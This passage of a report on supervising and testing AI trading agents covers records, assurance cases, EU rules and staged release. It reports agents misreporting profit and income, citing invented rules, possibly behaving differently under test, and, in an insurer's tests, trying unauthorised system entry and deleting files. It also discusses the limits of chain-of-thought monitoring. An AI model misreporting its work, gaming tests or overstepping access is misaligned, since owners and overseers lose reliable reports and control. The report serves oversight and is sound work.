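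Alerts can also direct a reviewer to the orders that most need attention. An experimental screen that DXRG tested on its agents' orders flagged about 640 over 47 days, or 14 a day. At five minutes each, one person could review them in a little over an hour a day. But a reviewer who checked only the flagged orders would have missed about two thirds of those that ended in liquidation, and might learn to dismiss the flags because most were false alarms.

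### Setting limits and reviewing the results

Setting limits in advance requires less attention than other forms of supervision, and it may be the only realistic form for a small account that trades often. The owner must decide how much the agent can lose, which assets it can trade and when it must stop. These limits are useful only if software enforces them between reviews.

Reviewers should look at costs and numbers of trades before profit, because a week's profit is mostly luck. The earlier agent, for example, trades $2,000 back and forth 20 times a day. After five days, an unskilled agent might be up $200 or down $1,000, depending on the market. But the reviewer can count 100 round trips at 20 basis points each and see that trading has cost $400, or 4% of the $10,000 account. That is enough reason to cut the number of trades before knowing whether the agent has skill.

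A firm with many agents can review a random sample of their actions. Reading 500 of DX Terminal Pro's 300,000 actions at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. A sample of that size would almost certainly include a faulty action if 1% of all actions were faulty. If one in 10,000 were faulty, or about 30 in total, the chance of including any would be only 5%. The firm should also examine the largest trades, the largest losses and every blocked order, because a random sample can easily miss rare faults.

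### What to record

Reviewers can examine only saved records. The table shows what they could learn from each type of record about the agent that bought 300 shares of ROAR at noon and another 300 at 2 p.m., when its owner wanted only one purchase.

| Record | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| The owner's exact instruction | Whether it allowed a second purchase |
| Everything the model saw, including its own notes | Whether the harness showed it the noon purchase |
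| The versions of the model, prompt and settings | Whether something had changed since the agent last behaved correctly |
| Tool calls and replies, including errors | Whether the agent thought the first order had failed |
| Orders, including blocked ones, and fills | What the agent tried to buy, what it got and at what price |
| Warnings, approvals and overrides | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |

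If the harness left the model's noon purchase out of the prompt, the developer should fix the harness. If the purchase was in the prompt and the model bought again, the owner may need clearer instructions or a different model. The order history would look the same in both cases.

FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. Settings should also be tracked, because owners change them. When Barton and colleagues analysed a past DXAP trade, they matched it to the prompt and settings in force when the trade was made, rather than the agent's current ones.

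The harness has to save these records as the agent trades, because nobody can reliably recreate them later. Storing them costs little. DX Terminal Pro processed about 70 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 280 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The agent should not be able to edit the records. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects tamper-evident logs to become normal. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes every later code invalid.

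Robinhood told Adoni that its support team can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. It is unclear how this would work when the customer gives the instruction in another company's app. If the conversation, the tool call and the order shared a reference number, an investigator could match the records, provided both companies kept them.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

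An agent's profit report is text written by a model, and it can be misleading even when every number in it is correct. Suppose an agent closes seven positions at a gain of $100 each and keeps three that are each down $400. It can accurately report seven winning trades and a realised profit of $700, although the account has lost $500 overall. Reports can also contain false numbers, as when DXAP's agents recorded funding income that their accounts had never received. An owner should calculate profit from the broker's balance, including open positions and fees, and adjust it for deposits and withdrawals. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers.

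Stated reasons are harder to check, because no broker has a record of why a model chose a trade. The survey *Agentic Trading* points out that making explanations match what an agent did requires structured records of its decisions. Even a complete record shows only what the model wrote, which may be a plausible reason that had little influence on its choice. In DXRG's early tests, the model cited a rule it had made up in more than half of its decisions to sell.

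A reviewer who has the original prompt can test an agent's stated reason for a trade. If the stated reason for a purchase is a headline, the reviewer can rerun the decision 20 times with the headline and 20 times without it. If the agent buys 14 times with it and 13 times without it, the headline probably made little difference. One rerun of each would not be enough, because some models changed their trade in most of DXRG's repeated tests.

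Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this alongside other safeguards but warns that it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which may make reading it less useful. A supervisor should stop a trade if the agent writes that it is buying because of an unannounced merger. But when the agent writes that it is following the owner's strategy, the supervisor still has to compare the trade with that strategy.

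## The evidence needed before an agent trades real money

Before an agent gets real money, someone has to decide whether its tests, limits and supervision are good enough together. One way is to write an assurance case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A good assurance case also includes a description of the evidence that would prove it wrong. Engineers have long written similar cases for nuclear plants and railways.

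Suppose an EU investment firm wants to run an agent for a client, who owns the account and has put in €100,000. The agent can buy and sell listed shares but cannot borrow, trade derivatives, bet on falling prices or withdraw money. An assurance case for this use would not cover the same agent trading crypto futures with five-times leverage.

### Four claims and what would refute them

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that would refute it |
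|---|---|---|
| Losses are bounded | Account permissions, a loss limit outside the model, and a calculation of what a sudden fall would cost | A test order that gets past a limit, or a loss limit that uses an old price |
| The agent keeps market rules | Tests with real temptations, and a log of every blocked order | A forbidden order that reaches the exchange |
| The firm can stop the agent | Timed drills under different conditions | Any order sent after the stop |
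| The owner understands the risk | Correct answers to questions about this account | Wrong answers, even with a signed disclosure |

Each claim needs to hold on its own, because a well-informed owner cannot make up for a kill switch that doesn't work. The technology company Certavixx Technologies made a similar point in its *Response to Consultation* when the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, consulted on AI in 2026. The response lists four faults that no strength elsewhere should offset: unrestricted access to customers' funds, unlimited use of tools, no tamper-proof record, and an untested emergency stop.

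The claim about losses is the easiest to support. Without borrowing, the owner can't lose more than €100,000, whatever the model does. A tighter bound takes more work. Suppose software stops the agent after a €10,000 loss and never lets it hold more than €60,000 of shares. The account could be down almost €10,000 when the market closes, and the shares could open lower the next morning before anyone can sell. The worst loss is then roughly:

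€10,000 + (overnight fall × €60,000)

An overnight fall of 10% would bring the loss to €16,000, and a fall of 20% to €22,000. The firm should therefore claim that losses will stay below €16,000 unless the shares fall more than 10% before it can sell them.

The firm can also use this calculation to test the owner's understanding. If the owner believes the account can lose at most €10,000, the fourth claim is false. The owner should also know that the case includes no claim about profit, since a few months of trading could not support one.

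Drills are better evidence that the firm can stop the agent than a description of the kill switch. Stephen, who answered the FSB's consultation as an individual, called for deactivation to be tested and pointed out that the FSB's draft says overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". The firm could run one drill while an order is partly filled, another while the AI company's service is down, and another when the usual supervisor is away. Each drill should check that no scheduled task restarts the agent an hour later.

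### What EU firms already have to test

RTS 6 already requires EU firms to do several kinds of testing. One of these, conformance testing, checks that the firm's system works correctly with the exchange's. It can show whether the exchange processes a cancellation correctly, but not whether the agent had a good reason to cancel.

Article 7 requires firms to test their algorithms in an environment separate from the one that sends real orders. For an agent, this separation has to cover its memory and tools as well as its connection to the exchange. Otherwise, a note saved during a test ("the owner wants 15,000 shares of ROAR") could affect a real trade a week later.

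Article 8, on controlled release, requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. A designated person must also authorise the deployment.

Firms must also stress test their systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. ESMA accepts that testing the whole process from order to settlement records is harder than sending messages, and asks for reasonable assurance. An agent that decides every five minutes would put little load on the systems even at double volume. The more relevant test is a day when prices fall 10% and the news is false, which doubling the volume does not simulate. RTS 6 separately requires algorithms to keep working effectively in stressed markets, so the firm has to build those scenarios too.

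Each year, the firm must review its algorithms, controls and compliance, and write a validation report. ESMA wants the firm to do this article by article and state clearly whether it complies with each. ESMA also tells national regulators to assess how the review accounts for the use of AI.

A firm can meet these duties only if it knows which strategy it is testing. ESMA describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective, and says that each strategy must be testable and distinguishable from others. An agent told only to "earn good returns" may buy rising shares in March and cheap ones in June. The firm cannot test a strategy before the agent devises it, so the prompt should name the permitted strategies, and the firm should treat any other as untested.

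### When an agent has changed enough to need new tests

RTS 6 requires new tests after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, new assets, changed risk limits and retrained machine-learning components. They do not include changes to prompts or memory, but ESMA says the list is not exhaustive.

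A supplier's model update usually involves retraining. The firm can ask for a fixed, dated version so that the model doesn't change without its knowledge. A new version also makes old backtests less useful. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers must check again what each new version may have memorized about every test period they reuse.

A new prompt should usually count as well. Before DX Terminal Pro's launch, moving the sentence about fees made the model mention them far more often. That edit added no information, so a firm can't safely judge a prompt change by how small it looks. The firm could run a short set of standard scenarios after every edit, and repeat the full tests if the results shift or if the edit concerns what the agent may trade.

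Memory is harder to classify because it changes as the agent works. Treating every saved note as a material change would require new tests after almost every decision, but if no notes counted, the agent could drift far from the version the firm tested, like the DXAP agent that followed a deleted strategy for weeks. ESMA's warning that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change applies here. The simplest solution is to clear the memory on a schedule and test the agent with its memory as full as it will get between clearings. A firm that wants permanent memory could rerun its standard scenarios every week with the agent's current notes.

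Testing also has to allow for a model giving different answers to the same question. FMSB says that validation should establish, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. Many language models would fail this standard if a supervisor applied it to individual trades, since repeating a question often changed the trade in DXRG's tests. Settings that remove chance from the model's choice of words would help make trades reproducible, but the agent could still make the same mistake every time, even if that mistake would be easier to study.

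A better standard is a reproducible failure rate. The firm would run each scenario many times and compare the rates before and after a change. Even 100 runs per version can be too few. Suppose the old version breaks a rule in 2 of 100 runs and the new version in 5 of 100. If both versions really fail 3.5% of the time, a gap at least this large would still appear about a third of the time. The order checks and the loss limit are ordinary software, so the firm can require them to give the same correct result every time.

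### How many clean decisions are enough

An agent that breaks no rules in testing may still break them later. As shown earlier, if n independent decisions include no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean decisions give a bound of about 1%. An agent that decides every five minutes around the clock makes 288 decisions a day, so this test can't rule out an average of about three violations a day.

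| Clean decisions in the test | Upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows at 288 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 3 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 2 a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 a year |
| 315,000 | 0.00095% | About 1 a year |

The agent makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so showing that it commits at most one violation a year takes about 315,000 test decisions without a violation, or three years' worth. If one violation occurs during the test, the total required rises to about 499,000 decisions.

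The test always requires three years' worth of decisions, however often the agent decides, so an agent that decides less often is easier to test. An agent that trades listed shares has little reason to decide at night. If it decides once an hour during an eight-hour trading day, it makes about 2,000 decisions a year, so about 6,000 clean decisions would be enough.

The *TradeGauntlet* simulation ran about 20,000 decisions for $18.60, so 315,000 would cost about $290 at the same rate. Making the decisions independent and realistic is much harder than paying for them. If the firm replays 288 decisions from each of about 1,100 days, those from the same day will resemble one another. With a correlation of only 0.05 between violations on the same day, the 315,000 decisions provide only as much evidence as roughly 20,500 independent ones, and the bound rises from one violation a year to about 15.

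The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases the firm tested, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

The firm doesn't need the model to be this reliable for rules that software can check. Suppose the agent tries to trade with its own waiting orders in 1% of its decisions, or about 1,050 times a year at the faster pace. If the order software misses one attempt in 10,000, about one self-trade will reach the exchange every ten years. The firm can show that miss rate by sending the software 30,000 varied forbidden orders and confirming that it blocks them all, which is far easier than proving that a language model will never send one.

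Checks on an agent's orders can't catch insider dealing, so the firm's best evidence against it is a regular check that the agent has no access to confidential files.

### Moving from tests to €100,000

The firm could release the agent in stages, so that a fault missed in one stage costs little in the next. The plan below is an illustration, not a regulator's standard, and the firm would have to set its own numbers. It assumes the agent makes one decision an hour while the exchange is open.

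| Stage | Money in the account | Shortest length | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | 6,000 varied decisions | No violation that the order checks would miss |
| Paper trading | None | 4 weeks | Positions always reconcile, and all stop drills succeed |
| Small real orders | €5,000 | 4 weeks and 100 fills | Average slippage is within the firm's budget |
| Partial funding | €25,000 | 3 months | The firm can explain every blocked order, and the owner passes the questions again |
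| Full funding | €100,000 | Until a material change or the annual validation | |

In the stages with real money, the agent stops after losing 10% of the stage's funding. If a fault is caught during the stage with small real orders, the owner would lose about €500, compared with about €10,000 under full funding. The agent also stops at once if a forbidden order reaches the exchange, if its records disagree with the broker's, or if it sends an order after a stop.

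An agent that is stopped after a loss may not be faulty, because the whole market may have fallen. The firm should still find the cause before restarting the agent. It should also count restarts, because an agent with only a 30% chance of passing a stage on each try has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Profit is not a criterion for moving up a stage.

The three middle stages take about five months, and AI companies now release new models more often than that. If every update sent the agent back to simulation, it might never reach full funding. The firm could keep trading with the tested version while the new one trades on paper, and switch only when the new version has passed. This works only while the AI company keeps the old version available.

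American bank regulators have accepted a similar approach for conventional models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, a bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. An agent's owner rarely has an urgent need to start trading, so there is a stronger case for small limits than for skipping tests.

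### Can the existing rules be extended?

FMSB currently sees no clear need for a separate regulatory framework for AI, because price collars, size limits and position limits work outside the model and cap the risk whatever the model does. As models become harder to explain, it wants firms to concentrate on monitoring outputs. For instance, firms can measure how accurate a forecast was even if nobody knows how the model produced it.

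FMSB's argument is strong for order controls, which work the same way regardless of who or what sent the order. It is weaker for testing, as FMSB partly concedes. In one of its case studies, two firms use market-making agents that learn from their own trades. FMSB says this much autonomy would make it harder for firms to test a system and to judge whether their controls are reasonably designed.

FMSB also relied partly on American model-risk guidance from 2011, which regulators replaced two months after its paper came out. As Certavixx told the FSB, the new guidance leaves out agentic AI. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance".

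The exclusion matters less than it may seem, because the same footnote says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. The guidance is also not enforceable, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it would not have bound a small firm with one trading agent. Still, the exclusion makes it harder to argue that model-risk rules already cover agents. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks must now work out the controls for themselves. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

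The FSB's position is between the two sides. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB's June consultation report, sets out 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions, including performance testing, human oversight and managing outside suppliers. The FSB says they all generally apply to every type of AI, though some can be more relevant to agents. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents pose "a distinct challenge for human oversight". Certavixx's response mentions specific controls in the draft, including an identifier for each agent, prohibited actions and two approvals for financial transactions.

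But the FSB did not intend these practices as an international standard, and said when it announced them that it had not developed them for the recent risks of frontier models (FSB, 2026). The final version came out on October 15. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that it covers agents, documentation and outside suppliers in more detail, and that the practices are still voluntary. It also includes a case from a large life insurer, whose tests showed that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and in which one agent tried to delete data files.

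Those who want new standards argue that firms should test whole systems rather than individual models. Certavixx wants assessments to include the prompts, memory, tools, permissions and points where people make decisions. It would require an assurance case before firms deploy the most important systems, and a new assessment whenever a defined event occurs, such as a model update or a new tool. Ramasamy, another respondent, points out that firms tend to validate models one at a time and so miss faults that arise when one AI component passes work to another. Certavixx has an interest in new standards because it promotes its own framework for this kind of assurance, while FMSB's member firms have an interest in avoiding new rules.

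Evidence from trading agents supports Certavixx's view of what firms should test. DXRG's agents changed their behaviour when a list of assets or a sentence in the prompt changed, even though the model stayed the same. Validating the model alone would have missed this. Reassessing after defined events, as Certavixx proposes, also suits agents better than a yearly review, because a supplier can change the model overnight.

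RTS 6 already covers algorithms, trading systems and strategies and requires new tests after material changes, so none of this means replacing it. ESMA could add prompts, tools and memory to its examples of such changes, and explain how firms should test a system whose answers vary. It could also adopt a suggestion that the consultancy MSP Advisory made to the FSB and treat a model's written reasoning as an unverified report, not as proof of how the model acted.

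These additions would do little for private customers who connect an outside assistant to their broker. The FSB wrote its practices for financial institutions, and nobody has a clear duty to prepare an assurance case for such an agent. The broker could supply much of the evidence, because it runs the order checks, can test the stop button and sees every order. But it may not know which model or prompt the customer is using, or when either changes.
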